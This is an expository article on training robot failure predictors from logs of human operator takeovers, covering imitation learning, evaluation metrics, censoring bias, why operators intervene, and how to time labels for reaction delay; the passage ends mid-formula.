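# Predicting robot failures from records of human takeovers

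## What is a failure predictor, and why train it on human takeovers?

A failure predictor is a model that runs alongside a robot and continually scores how likely the current attempt at a task is to fail. When the score is high enough, the robot can stop, back up or call a person. Training the model requires examples of the robot going wrong, preferably with some indication of when. Robots working under human supervision routinely produce such examples, because a person takes over when the robot gets into trouble and the system records when that happened.

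Suppose a robot arm must push a close-fitting part into a hole. The log holds ten frames a second, each with the camera images, the joint positions, the motor command and a flag that is true whenever a person is controlling the arm. In one run the part tips slightly at frame 180, eighteen seconds in. By frame 190 it has jammed against the rim, and the arm keeps pushing. The operator takes over at frame 200, works the part loose, seats it, and hands control back at frame 250. The arm withdraws, and the run ends at frame 300 as a success.

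### Why a robot that learns by imitation drifts into errors

The arm's learned controller is a policy, which maps what the robot observes to what it does next. The simplest way to get a policy from human examples is behavior cloning, which *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes as learning from demonstrated pairs of observation and action. An operator steers the arm through the insertion many times. Training then adjusts the parameters θ of a neural network to maximize the average of log π_θ(a | s) over the recorded pairs of state s and action a, which makes the operator's actions as probable as possible in the recorded states.

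That objective doesn't cover what happens after a mistake. Skilled operators rarely tip the part, so the demonstrations contain few tipped parts. Once the part has tipped, the policy's next command is close to a guess, and a bad guess tips it further. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, calls this mismatch between training data and deployment data covariate shift. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the resulting spiral, in which each deviation leads to less familiar states where the policy is even less accurate.

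Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each of T steps and, in the worst case, never recovers. Each mistake then spoils every remaining step, and the expected number of spoiled steps is about εT²/2. With one mistake per thousand frames and a run of 300 frames, that is 45 frames, against 0.3 if each mistake spoiled only its own frame. This quadratic growth is the upper limit for plain behavior cloning in discrete settings, according to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025). Errors can grow faster for robot arms, which move continuously. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task even when the physical system is stable, because the imperfect policy and the system feed back into each other. The same paper offers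 preliminary evidence that expert data with good coverage prevents this exponential growth. It would therefore help to have expert data from the states that the policy reaches through its own mistakes.

### Run, correct, retrain

Interactive imitation learning collects human corrections of a learner's behavior. In its classic form, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an expert supplies the right action for states the learner has visited, and these labels are added to the training set. According to *FailPoint-X* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a 2019 variant called HG-DAgger lets the person decide when to take over and when to hand back control, so the corrections come as unbroken stretches of human control.

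Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, turned the idea into a working routine named Sirius. They train a first policy on a small set of demonstrations. The robot then works under that policy while an operator watches and corrects it. They add the new log to the old data, train a new policy on the combined set, and put the robot back to work. Each cycle is a deployment round. In their experiments, a round ended when the number of frames under human control reached a third of the number of frames in the original demonstrations. They ran three rounds on each of four tasks, including fitting gears onto shafts. Human and robot together succeeded every time, and the share of frames that needed human control fell from round to round, though each task had only one operator.

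Sirius is human-gated, meaning that a person watches throughout and decides when to take over. Liu and colleagues chose this for reliability, but they note that it requires constant supervision. In a robot-gated system, the robot's own monitor determines when to call the person. In the *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) user study, participants had to monitor all the robots continuously under human gating. Under robot gating, they played a card-matching game until a robot alerted them, and their score counted matched cards as well as completed tasks.

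Robot gating frees the person only if the monitor requests help at the right moments. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) points out that too many requests add to the operator's workload, and that a late one can leave a failure beyond repair. Timing these requests is the main practical use for a failure predictor, and human takeovers are a natural source of training data for it. HG-DAgger already used takeovers in a small way. It set an alarm threshold on the policy's uncertainty from the states in which drivers had taken over, as noted in *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of some 150 methods for judging robot behavior.

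Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, trained a failure classifier on human takeovers. In the first round, the operator decided when to take over, and those takeovers supplied the labels. In later rounds, the robot called the operator, who then watched and decided whether to intervene. On a real gear-assembly task, robot and operator together succeeded in 82.9% of runs by the third round, against 70% with ThriftyDAgger at a similar number of interventions. Besides the classifier, the system included a novelty detector, which flags observations unlike its reference data and uses no failure labels.

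### Scores, thresholds and how to grade them

At each frame t, a failure predictor computes a score s_t from what the robot has logged so far and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold δ_t. *SAFE* (2025) uses this definition for its detector for vision-language-action models (policies that take camera images and a written instruction), where an alarm means that the robot aborts or a person takes over. SAFE sets the threshold, which may vary over the run, from successful runs so that, under certain statistical assumptions, the score of a new successful run stays below it throughout with a chosen probability.

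The right threshold for raising an alarm depends on how much harm a missed failure could do. FIPER, the predictor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), combines a score for unusual observations with a score for uncertain actions. Raising an alarm only when both scores crossed their thresholds cut false alarms and still caught 91% of failures. Raising one when either score crossed its threshold gave earlier alarms and missed fewer failures, which may suit a robot that could hurt someone.

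Ten frames from the insertion arm are enough to define the usual measures. Three of them show the part going wrong, and the predictor has scored them all:

| Score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | failing | normal | failing | normal | normal | failing | normal | normal | normal | normal |

With the threshold at 0.60, four frames set off the alarm, and two of those are failing. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, here 2/4 or 0.50. Recall, also known as the true-positive rate, is the share of failing frames that the alarm catches: 2/3, or 0.67. The false-positive rate is the share of normal frames that set it off, 2/7 or 0.29. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches the last failing frame, so recall rises to 1, but the false-positive rate rises too, to 3/7. (Even a low rate can be a nuisance.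 At ten frames a second, 5% means 30 frames of false alarm in every minute of good work.)

Average precision and AUROC measure the quality of the whole ranking, without a threshold. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at each failing frame, counting down from the highest score. Here, the mean of 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6 is 0.72. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen failing frame scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. The failing frame scores higher in 17 of the 21 possible pairings, so AUROC is 0.81, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

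Unlike average precision, AUROC doesn't depend on how rare failures are, so a predictor with a high AUROC can still raise so many false alarms that people learn to ignore it. If we replace each normal frame with ten copies that have the same score, AUROC stays at 0.81 and the false-positive rate at 0.29, but average precision drops to 0.42, and only 2 of the 22 alarms at the 0.60 threshold are correct.

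### Where the failure labels come from

All of this presupposes that someone or something has said which frames are failing. There are three common sources, and they would give quite different accounts of the jam:

| Source of labels | Main cost | What it reveals about the jam |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome of the episode | One success-or-failure mark per run, and enough failed runs to learn from | Nothing: the run counts as a success |
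| Manual annotation of video | A person's time for each clip | The part began to tip somewhere around frame 180 |
| Takeover flag | Nothing beyond the supervision itself | An operator had judged the run to be going wrong by frame 200 |

The outcome of an episode is a single bit, success or failure. It is easy to record, but collecting enough failures can take effort. For its real-robot tests, SAFE needed 30 successful and 30 failed runs on each of 13 tasks, 780 in all. The outcome also doesn't show when a run started to go wrong. If nobody had rescued the part and the run had failed, a predictor trained on outcomes would treat all 300 frames as failing, including the 180 in which the arm did nothing wrong. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) say this makes alarms come too early or too late.

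To fix this, they first trained the predictor on irregularities in the robot's own commands, then on the 15% of training runs in which they had marked by hand when failure began. With one policy, frame-level AUROC on unfamiliar tasks was 0.91, against 0.77 for the corresponding version of SAFE. With another policy, OpenVLA, SAFE was slightly ahead on the same measure. A plain network trained only on the marked 15% reached just 0.62 with the first policy, well below SAFE. Marking when failure began seems to help, but a few marked runs do not make up for a lack of data.

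Manual annotation is the best way to date the start of a failure, and it may take less work than its reputation suggests. Li and colleagues report 5.4 hours of annotation for a released set of 629 failures, or about half a minute each. But they used a single annotator and worked in simulation, where failures are harmless. Because the start of a failure is often ambiguous, they had the annotator mark an interval, usually 10 to 40 frames (0.5 to 2 seconds) long, rather than an exact moment.

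Using a model to label when a robot failed has had mixed success. In *WorldGuide* (2026), a vision-language model watches each video and gives the moment of failure to a tenth of a second. It is told to give its best estimate in mildly ambiguous cases, and people check a random sample of its labels. In *ValueFormer*, Sa, Stulov and Bhageria (2026) tried a model on a coarser task, naming the stage at which a run failed. The model was off by 21% of the episode on average, and they considered an error of 10% usable.

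Sa and colleagues work at Chef Robotics on a two-armed station that makes sandwiches. They object to manual annotation because a fleet produces more failures than a person can review, so they used the takeover flag their station already logged. Each unbroken stretch of the flag is one takeover, which starts when the operator judged the state bad and ends when the operator returned control after repairing it.

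One experiment compared a predictor trained only on manual annotations with one that also had takeover labels, testing both on 24 held-out episodes. Average precision rose from 0.38 to 0.82 and AUROC from 0.69 to 0.94. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the share of mistakes flagged before the takeover began rose from 35% to 95%. Tuning does not explain the gap, since all 48 configurations with takeover labels beat all 6 without them. But the better predictor also trained on additional runs from the same collection as the test runs, and the test labels were themselves takeovers. The experiment also covered only one task at one station.

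### The case for takeovers

For a robot in actual use, the most important reason to train on takeovers is safety. A predictor that learns from failures needs the robot to fail, and failures in deployment can be catastrophic. The central argument of Liu and colleagues' 2023 paper is that takeovers mark the moments when a person thought the robot was at risk, so the predictor can learn without anyone letting the robot fail. In the insertion example, nobody has to break a part to obtain a label. ThriftyDAgger, by contrast, needs extra runs of the unaided policy to gather failures for its estimate of risk.

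The labels also come from supervision that is happening anyway, and each has a time stamp. The policy and its mistakes change with every deployment round, but new takeovers provide labels to keep the predictor up to date. Takeovers are also human judgments, which Wan and colleagues rate as the labels closest to what the task is meant to achieve, but ordinarily costly and sparse.

The takeover flag is free only where someone is already paying an operator to watch, as in the fully supervised first round of 2023. It records the operator's opinion, which may be wrong about whether the run would have failed, and it records it late because people take time to react. The moment a takeover starts adds evidence about failure only if a person chose that moment. The takeovers that Li and colleagues collected look much the same in a log as ones an operator chose to start, with a human at the controls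 and a recovery at the end, but the experimenters' protocol drew their starting frames at random from intervals marked beforehand. The same person marked the intervals and did the steering, so the intervals already reflect that person's judgment of when things went wrong, and the exact starting frame adds nothing to it.

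## What does a takeover say about whether the robot would have failed?

When the operator took over the insertion arm at frame 200, the part had been jammed against the rim for a second. Without the takeover, the arm might have kept pushing until the part broke, or it might have slipped, let the part tip back and seated it. A failure predictor is meant to predict counterfactual failures, which are failures that would have happened had nobody taken over. We can't tell from the record whether this would have been one, because the operator's actions replaced the rest of the arm's attempt. Finding out would require simulating the rest of the run without the takeover.

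### A perfect predictor of takeovers

Suppose the arm attempts 1,000 insertions and would fail in 50 without help. The operator takes over in 60 attempts, 40 of which would have failed, and misses the other 10 failures.

| | Would have failed | Would have succeeded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator takes over | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Operator does not | 10 | 930 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

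Now imagine a predictor that reproduces the operator's decisions exactly. Against the log it is flawless. Against counterfactual failure, its precision is 40/60, or 67%, and its recall is 40/50, or 80%. A bigger network would not help, and neither would more data of the same kind. (Grading on takeovers also penalizes a predictor that picks out exactly the 50 failures, giving it 80% precision and 67% recall.)

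The operator's missed failures are easier to correct for than the unneeded takeovers. The 10 missed failures appear in any log that also records the outcome of each episode. Labelling both takeovers and unrescued failures as positive gives 70 episodes, including all 50 failures, which raises recall to 100% and precision to 71%. The 20 unneeded takeovers are harder to correct for because the log doesn't distinguish them from the 40 needed ones. Based on the log alone, the number of episodes that would have failed without a takeover could be anywhere from 10 to 70.

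### Takeovers as censored failure times

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long an event takes to happen when some observations end early. Let T be the time the arm would fail without help and C the time the operator takes over. The log records only the earlier of the two times and which one it was. If the takeover comes first, the failure time is censored, meaning the arm would have failed after C, if at all.

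The standard way to estimate survival from such data is the Kaplan–Meier method. Each time a failure occurs, the method multiplies the running survival estimate by 1 − d/n, where d is the number of failures at that time and n is the number of runs still under observation. Censored runs drop out of n. The method assumes that the runs that drop out have the same future risk as the ones that stay, a condition that *Pitfalls and perils of survival analysis under incorrect assumptions* describes as non-informative or independent censoring. A timer that stopped runs at random would satisfy this condition, but an operator who steps in because failure looks near violates it. In *Relaxing the independent censoring assumption in the Cox proportional hazards model*, Jackson, White and colleagues (2014) give as their most extreme case a patient who leaves a study because failure is about to occur, which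 is the usual reason for stepping in when supervising a robot.

The error can be large. Suppose all 60 takeovers happen before the first unrescued failure. That leaves 940 runs, of which 10 fail, so the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the failure rate is 1.1%, while the true rate is 5%. The estimate is too low because the method assumes the 60 rescued runs had the same 1.1% risk as the rest, which implies less than one failure among them instead of 40. Counting every takeover as a failure gives 7%, which is too high. *Survival Analysis Part I*, a medical tutorial, notes that informative censoring does little harm when few patients drop out. Here only 6% of the runs drop out, but that is enough to distort the estimate because they outnumber the recorded failures six to one.

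Other standard estimates go wrong for the same reason. The Cox proportional hazards model estimates how much a feature, such as high contact force, multiplies the momentary risk of failure. If operators step in when the force is high, few high-force runs reach failure, and high force can look harmless. Mean time between failures is overestimated if takeovers count as ordinary interruptions. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) describes a robot benchmark that applies Kaplan–Meier to the time a robot needs to complete an operation. The benchmark treats timeouts and runs stopped by the operator as censored, and safety stops as failures. This is reasonable as long as operators do not stop a run because it looks hopeless.

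Statisticians have two common responses, but neither solves the problem of the missing outcome. One is inverse probability of censoring weighting, which *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* recommends considering when censoring looks informative. It gives extra weight to runs that resembled the censored ones but continued. If the operator rescues every jammed part, however, there are no unrescued jams to weight. The other is sensitivity analysis. Jackson and colleagues assume that the risk of failure rises by a chosen factor at the moment of censoring, fill in the missing failure times on that assumption, and check how much the conclusions change. The right factor can't be estimated from the data. In the example it would be about 100, so an analyst who cautiously doubled or tripled the risk would still get a failure rate of just over 1%.

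The same problem arises in training medical predictors. Dyagilev and Saria (2015), in *Learning (Predictive) Risk Scores in the Presence of Censoring due to Interventions*, point out that a severity score trained on later adverse events is biased because treatment prevents some of those events, and that it generalizes poorly to places with different treatment habits. A robot predictor trained only on the outcomes of supervised runs would similarly learn that jammed parts end up seated, because supervisors step in. Training on takeovers avoids that mistake, but the predictor still depends on the supervisors' habits.

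### Why people take over

The harm done by the 20 unneeded takeovers depends on their cause. If the operator sometimes bumps the controller, those runs look the same as other sound runs in the camera images. A well-trained predictor would then put the chance of a takeover at about 2% in every sound run (20 in 950) and at 80% in runs headed for failure, assuming the two kinds of run look different. Any threshold between those values would separate them perfectly, making the predictor more accurate than the labels it was trained on. But if the operator takes over whenever the arm hesitates above the hole, the predictor will learn to raise an alarm for hesitation, because it is visible in the images.

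It matters why people step in, but a takeover flag alone doesn't record the reason. Wan and colleagues note that a takeover may prevent an unsafe action or a merely unproductive one. People also take over out of caution or to teach the robot.

| Reason for the takeover | What it suggests about the unaided run | What the log would need to record |
|---|---|---|
| Averting a failure | It would probably have failed | The operator's stated reason, with contact forces and distances at the onset |
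| Impatience with stalled progress | It might have succeeded late, or timed out | Time since the last progress, and the time limit |
| Caution | It had some chance of failing, perhaps a small one | Who the operator was, how experienced, and what a failure would have cost |
| Teaching | Little or nothing | The instructions in force, and whether the takeover was planned |

When operators take over to teach the robot, the takeover labels can be almost the reverse of what a failure predictor needs. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) give a procedure for operators who help a robot learn by trial and error. The operator performs the first three to five episodes in full. After that, if the robot goes badly off course, the operator leaves it alone until time runs out, so that it can explore. If the same deviation happens twice in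 the same place, then in the next episode the operator steps in early. After five failed episodes in a row, the operator gives another full demonstration. Zhao and colleagues concede that nobody can follow this procedure strictly. To the extent that people do, some of the worst errors in the log have no takeover, while some of the longest takeovers begin before the robot has done anything wrong. The procedure makes sense for teaching, but a failure predictor trained on such a log without the instructions would learn to treat some serious errors as safe and some demonstrations as failures.

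Letting people choose when to take over has its own drawback, because the reason for any given takeover can then only be guessed. In the user study for *MILE* (2025), a method that models when and how people intervene, ten participants watched three runs of the robot's policy and could then take over at any time, with no guidance on how often.

### Stalled progress

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on what prompts a takeover. Eight people with teleoperation experience each supervised a simulated robot as it learned three manipulation tasks. They watched two camera views and could take control with a SpaceMouse, a small six-axis joystick. The 24 training runs produced about 2,000 episodes and 200,000 recorded steps, with a human in control for about 40,000 of those steps.

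To judge the robot's behavior before each takeover, the researchers trained a separate reference policy for each task, whose value function V\* is higher when fewer steps remain to the goal. They first tested the assumption, built into earlier simulated supervisors, that people react to bad individual actions. The robot's actions at takeovers were about as good, relative to the best available action, as its actions at other times. Progress over the preceding k steps, V\*(s_t) − V\*(s_{t−k}), distinguished takeovers from other moments much better, and takeovers tended to follow a plateau or drop in V\*.

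This suggests that many takeovers belong in the table's second row, where failure is least certain. The instructions may have contributed, though, because participants were told to step in when they judged the robot to be unsuccessful or making too little progress. Stalling is also only a partial explanation. Teegavarapu and colleagues built a simple model in which takeovers become more likely when recent progress falls below a threshold, and tested it on held-out takeovers. It had a precision of 17.5% and a recall of 60.6%, while random guessing at the human rate scored 8.4% on both. The model's precision was about twice chance, but more than four in five of the moments it picked had no takeover.

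### How good are the corrections?

A correction that is clearly better than what the robot was about to do may suggest that the robot needed it, but Teegavarapu and colleagues found that many corrections were not better. They compared the two actions using Q\*, the value of taking a given action and then following the reference policy. The human action scored higher in between 51.8% and 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant, and the lower figure is barely better than chance. In addition, 30.1% of takeovers left the robot further from the goal than when they began.

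Whether the robot would have failed without a takeover depends on how its own policy would have continued. Q\* instead assumes that a competent policy acts from the next step onward. A robot left alone could well have stayed stuck even if its first action was better than the person's, so these figures do not show that 30 to 48% of the takeovers were unnecessary.

Corrections can also look poor because of the control interface rather than the operator's judgment. *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics and three universities, studies a humanoid robot that an operator controls through motion capture. When a supervisor spots a likely failure, the robot pauses, and the operator copies its pose as closely as possible before taking control. Even skilled operators hesitate at first, sometimes pulling the hand back before they make progress. A policy trained to imitate all the corrections did worse on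 both test tasks than one trained on demonstrations alone, and it often hesitated too. *ROVE* instead trained a model to estimate which actions help, and used it to favor those actions. Over three rounds, success at erasing a whiteboard rose from 45% to 80%.

They also tested where to put the penalty for the robot's near-failure. With other settings equal, the policy succeeded in 50% of trials when the penalty was at the start of the takeover and 65% when it was after the hesitant phase, a difference of three trials out of twenty. Still, it would be risky for a failure predictor to treat every frame under human control as an example of things going well. The researchers also delete the pause from the log, but the start of the pause is useful for failure prediction because it is closer to the moment when the supervisor made the judgment.

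Sometimes the correction causes the failure. *Body and Soul* (2026) ran the same scenes with and without a supervisor, which was an AI model. In 11 scenes, the robot succeeded alone but failed under supervision, and the supervisor had intervened in all 11. In three of them, a corrective grasp missed and the takeover tool then kept the gripper closed, which ruled out a second try. A robot can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so the unsupervised run doesn't establish exactly what would have happened without the takeover. Still, the results show that a failure after a takeover doesn't prove the takeover was needed.

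### Different operators, different labels

People also disagree about when to step in. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, showed 27 participants identical recordings of a simulated robot exploring four tunnel maps. Participants could intervene once per map, by placing a waypoint for the robot to drive to. In each map the robot got stuck at a point the designers had chosen, and the reference time was ten seconds later.

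The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and 5 experienced participants, who waited until closer to the designed failure. Novices reacted to obvious signs, such as the robot stopping near a wall. One intermediate participant gave a stuck robot 10 to 20 seconds because it sometimes recovers on its own, and an experienced one thought in hindsight that the robot might have recovered if they had waited longer. The evidence is weaker than the reported significance suggests, because only five participants were experienced and the analysis appears to treat the 108 interventions as independent although each person contributed four.

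Jiang, Sikka and colleagues then ran the simulation forward, both with each participant's waypoint and with no intervention. The robot covered about as much ground after novice interventions as it did alone. On one map it did better alone than with human help. Novices reported slightly more confidence than experts, so asking operators how sure they are might not identify the good interventions.

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) models such differences simply. Error accumulates as the robot runs, and the person takes over when the total passes a personal threshold α, so a higher α means a later takeover. An operator with a lower α than the one in the example might take over in 120 of the same 1,000 insertions, 48 of them headed for failure. The labels would then have 40% precision and 96% recall, though the arm has not changed. Zhao and colleagues used one operator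 throughout their online training for consistency, but a predictor trained on those labels would learn that person's threshold.

### When the operator's judgment is the right target

The 20 "false" takeovers in the example may still be good labels if the purpose of an alarm is to call a person. In that case, perhaps the alarm should go off when a person would want to be called, whether or not the robot would have failed. An operator who weighs the costs should step in whenever the probability of failure exceeds c/L, where c is the cost of a takeover and L is the loss from a failure that the takeover would prevent. If a broken part costs 20 times as much as a takeover, the threshold is 5%. Of the takeovers made right at that threshold, 19 in 20 will turn out to have been unneeded, even though the operator made no mistake in stepping in.

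Some systems adopt this target. AIM, a method covered in Wan and colleagues' survey, learns to approximate the human's own rule for intervening and uses it to decide when to ask for help, though it was tested in simulated driving and grid-world navigation. Most participants in the tunnel study, especially novices, preferred that the robot ask for help.

I find the reply more convincing for unneeded takeovers than for missed failures.

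## How are takeovers turned into frame-by-frame labels when people react late?

Even if the operator's judgment is the right thing to predict, the takeover flag records it late. A predictor that matched the flag frame by frame would raise its alarm just as the operator took the controls, too late to be useful. Useful labels must also cover the earlier frames in which the arm was already going wrong but nobody had acted, and the log doesn't show where those frames begin.

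### From the error to the release

The error in the insertion run occurs at 18.0 s, when the part tips. The operator notices perhaps at 19.0 s, when the part jams and the arm stops descending. They wait briefly for the arm to free itself, decide that it won't, and take the controls at 20.0 s (the onset). The repair lasts until the part is seated, and the operator releases control at 25.0 s. The log records only the onset and the release, not the error, the notice, the decision or the repair.

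How soon someone notices a failure depends on what they can see. At the sandwich station, Sa and colleagues found that a missed grasp shows up in the wrist camera's close-up view several seconds before its consequence is visible from above, so an operator watching the overhead view would notice the problem that much later. Some people also wait on purpose before taking over, as one participant did in the tunnel study by Jiang, Sikka and colleagues.

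The delay can also be negative. Operators who follow the teaching procedure of Zhao and colleagues sometimes take over before anything has gone wrong.

### A fixed window before each takeover

The simplest correction assumes that the delay is always the same. In Sirius, Liu and colleagues observed that their operator took an average of 2 seconds, or about 15 robot actions, to react. They therefore labeled the 15 actions before every takeover as a separate class and gave it zero weight in training, so that the policy would not imitate the actions that had led to trouble. When they treated those actions as ordinary robot data, the policy did worse on both simulated tasks.

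For that purpose the boundary can be rough, since dropping a few good frames from a large log costs little. A failure predictor uses the same segment as its examples of failure, so every misplaced frame becomes a wrong answer in its training data. (The three-class failure classifier of 2023 faces this problem too.)

Other methods use similar windows. According to *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026), Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) labels states as bad from shortly before the takeover until shortly before the person releases control. The window starts before the takeover because people respond late, and it extends into the recovery because the recovery also passes through states that the robot should avoid. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) marks the K actions before each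 takeover as undesirable.

In another insertion, the part tips at 12.0 s. At ten frames a second, a 2-second window covers the 20 frames before the takeover. If the operator takes over at 14.0 s, the window starts just as the part tips. If they take over at 12.8 s, the window starts at 10.8 s and 12 good frames count as failing. If they take over at 15.5 s, it starts at 13.5 s and 15 bad frames count as normal.

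Both delays are plausible. In *Mirror Eyes* (2025), 33 people told a robot to stop when they saw it making a mistake. Their stop times, measured from the start of the robot's routine, had a standard deviation of about 2.4 seconds for errors in the first step and 2.3 seconds for errors in the second. That spread is larger than Sirius's entire window. Some of it comes from the two robot displays that the experiment compared, and speaking a command differs from taking the controls, so these figures are only a rough guide to takeovers.

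### Why more data does not average the errors away

If an annotator flipped one label in ten at random, training on a large log would offset most of the effect. About nine in ten failing frames and nine in ten normal frames would still have the right label, so the predictor would learn to score failing frames higher.

Collecting more data doesn't correct for reaction delay, because the length of the delay depends on the kind of error. Suppose that in 50 of 1,000 insertions the part tips so gradually that operators always intervene 3.5 seconds after the tipping starts. The 2-second window misses the first 1.5 seconds, so 750 frames of a part starting to tip are labeled normal. Ten times as many insertions would give 7,500 such frames, and the predictor would classify a slight tilt as harmless with even higher confidence.

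Wrong labels do less harm when the failure is sudden. Suppose that in another 50 insertions the part slips from the gripper and operators react within 0.8 seconds. The window marks 12 frames of normal approach as failing. But the arm makes the same approach in the other insertions, where those frames are labeled normal, so only about 5% of approach frames are mislabeled. More data would not bring that share to zero, but ordinary runs keep it small. Ordinary runs can't offset the wrong labels on a gradual tilt, because a part tilts only when something is wrong.

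A predictor trained this way would therefore be latest in flagging slow failures, which leave the most time for a warning. It would also slightly overestimate the risk of failure at any stage of the task where sudden failures are common.

The delay may also change with the robot. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, cite their earlier study, in which people corrected a robot sooner, sometimes needlessly, when it looked more competent. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* assumes the opposite, that people wait longer as they learn to trust an improving policy. Either way, a window measured in the first deployment round may no longer fit a few rounds later.

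### ValueFormer: move the label and leave out the doubtful frames

ValueFormer, the predictor that Sa and colleagues built for their sandwich station, handles the delay in more detail. It reads eight seconds of camera images and joint positions, then outputs a failure score for raising alarms and a smooth value that tracks progress through the task.

For the failure score, Sa and colleagues label frames as failing from 1.5 seconds before the takeover onset to 3 seconds after it. They exclude frames from 5 to 1.5 seconds before the onset from the training loss because they can't tell whether the robot was already in trouble. The progress value changes more gradually. It starts falling 5 seconds before the onset, reaches a fifth of its usual level 1.5 seconds before, stays there until halfway through the takeover, and returns to its usual level by the release.

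Applied to the first insertion run, with its onset at 20.0 s and release at 25.0 s, the scheme gives these training targets:

| Time in the run | Label for the failure score | Multiplier on the progress value | Weight in the value loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15.0 s | Normal | 1 | Full |
| 15.0 to 18.5 s | Left out | Falls from 1 to 0.2 | Full |
| 18.5 to 22.5 s | Failing | 0.2 | Half |
| 22.5 to 23.0 s | Failing | Starts to rise | Half |
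| 23.0 to 25.0 s | Normal | Rises to 1 | Half |
| After 25.0 s | Normal | 1 | Full |

The part tipped at 18.0 s, so the first half-second after it tipped falls in the omitted stretch, and no frame before the onset has a wrong label. Frames during the takeover get half weight because they show the person's actions, which are weaker evidence about how well the policy is doing. Sa and colleagues fixed that weight without trying others. They also drew only 20% of the training frames from takeover labels, which they considered noisier than their manual annotations.

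The takeover data came from 134 rollouts with 333 takeovers, and 24 of the rollouts were held out for testing. Adding this data raised average precision from 0.38 to 0.82, and the model flagged 95% of mistakes before the operator reacted. The median time between the first sustained alert and the takeover onset rose from 1.2 to 2.4 seconds. An alert counted as sustained only if the score stayed above the threshold on consecutive checks half a second apart.

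### How much does the 95% prove?

The test favors the model with takeover labels in several ways. Sa and colleagues acknowledge that testing against takeover-based labels measures agreement with the operator. They exempt lead time from this caveat because the raw flag sets the onset regardless of the training labels.

That exception is too generous. A model that reproduced the shifted labels perfectly would flag every takeover 1.5 seconds ahead, so much of the 95% may show only that the model learned its labels. The median lead of 2.4 seconds exceeds the shift by 0.9 seconds, but training did not penalize alarms in that interval because those frames were left out of the loss. Still, the shift alone could not have produced early alarms. The model receives only past frames, so something in the images must have distinguished the seconds before a takeover from ordinary work.

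Sa and colleagues tried a second version with a 2-second shift and a run-up starting 6 seconds before the onset, and takeover labels helped there too. But both versions shift the label, so the results don't show how a model trained on the raw flag would have performed.

Part of the gain may also come from the training runs themselves, since only the model with takeover labels was trained on runs from the test collection. It would have been fairer to annotate the 110 remaining takeover rollouts by hand and train the second model on those. Both models would then have been trained on runs from that collection, and any difference in their results would have come from the labels.

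Sa and colleagues also report that the predictions lag the true failure by several seconds, roughly half the length of the model's eight-second history. The model can lag this much and still flag 95% of mistakes before the operator reacts only if the operator is even slower. If a prediction came four seconds after the mistake and 2.4 seconds before the takeover, the takeover would come 6.4 seconds after the mistake. The omitted run-up covers only the 5 seconds before the takeover, so the first 1.4 seconds of that failure would count as normal. The four-second lag and the 2.4-second lead may describe different failures, so this only hints that the 1.5-second shift is too small for some of them.

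Part of the lag probably comes from the model. Sa and colleagues cut its history from 16 seconds to 8 because the longer history blurred the moment a mistake begins.

### Soft labels

Each frame can be labeled with the probability that the error has already happened, instead of using a hard boundary. The idea comes from robots that learn from people pressing a button for good or bad behavior. These robots act so rapidly that it is unclear which action the person meant. *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2024) describes two versions. Warnell and colleagues estimated the distribution of the trainer's delays, and Knox and Stone described the delay with a probability density.

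For takeovers, the label of a frame x seconds before the onset would be the probability that the delay was at least x. Suppose measurements on the insertion arm show that a quarter of takeovers come 0.8 seconds after the error, half after 2 seconds and a quarter after 3.5 seconds. Frames in the last 0.8 seconds before the onset then get a label of 1, because the error had certainly happened. Frames between 0.8 and 2 seconds before it get 0.75, frames between 2 and 3.5 seconds get 0.25, and earlier ones get 0. (Discounting, which value functions use to spread blame backward, gives a similar slope.)

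These labels are right on average if the delay doesn't depend on the kind of error. If every gradual tilt takes 3.5 seconds to notice, its first frames get 0.25 when they should get 1, and more data will not change that. Letting the delay distribution depend on what the robot is doing would help. Someone also has to measure the delays by finding out when the errors happened in at least a sample of runs.

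Wang and colleagues do let the distribution depend on the robot's behavior, but they model when people act rather than when errors occur. Their network takes seven features of a robot arm's planned motion, such as its distance from the goal, how directly it is heading there and how easy its intention is to read. At each time step, it outputs the probability that a person will have corrected the robot by then. The training target is 0 before the correction and 1 afterwards, and the difference between successive outputs gives the chance of a correction at each step. They found that timing helped infer what a person wanted from the first moments of a correction, but did little to refine the exact requirements of the task. If the network's output were used as a failure label, it would include people's reaction delay, because it rises when people usually step in.

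### Modelling why people wait

Another approach is to explain the delay. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* does this with its model in which errors add up until they pass a personal threshold. With c\*(s, a) as the cost the person assigns to an action a in state s, they take over at time t when

c\*(s_{t−w}, a_{t−w}) + … + c\*(s_t, a_t) > α,

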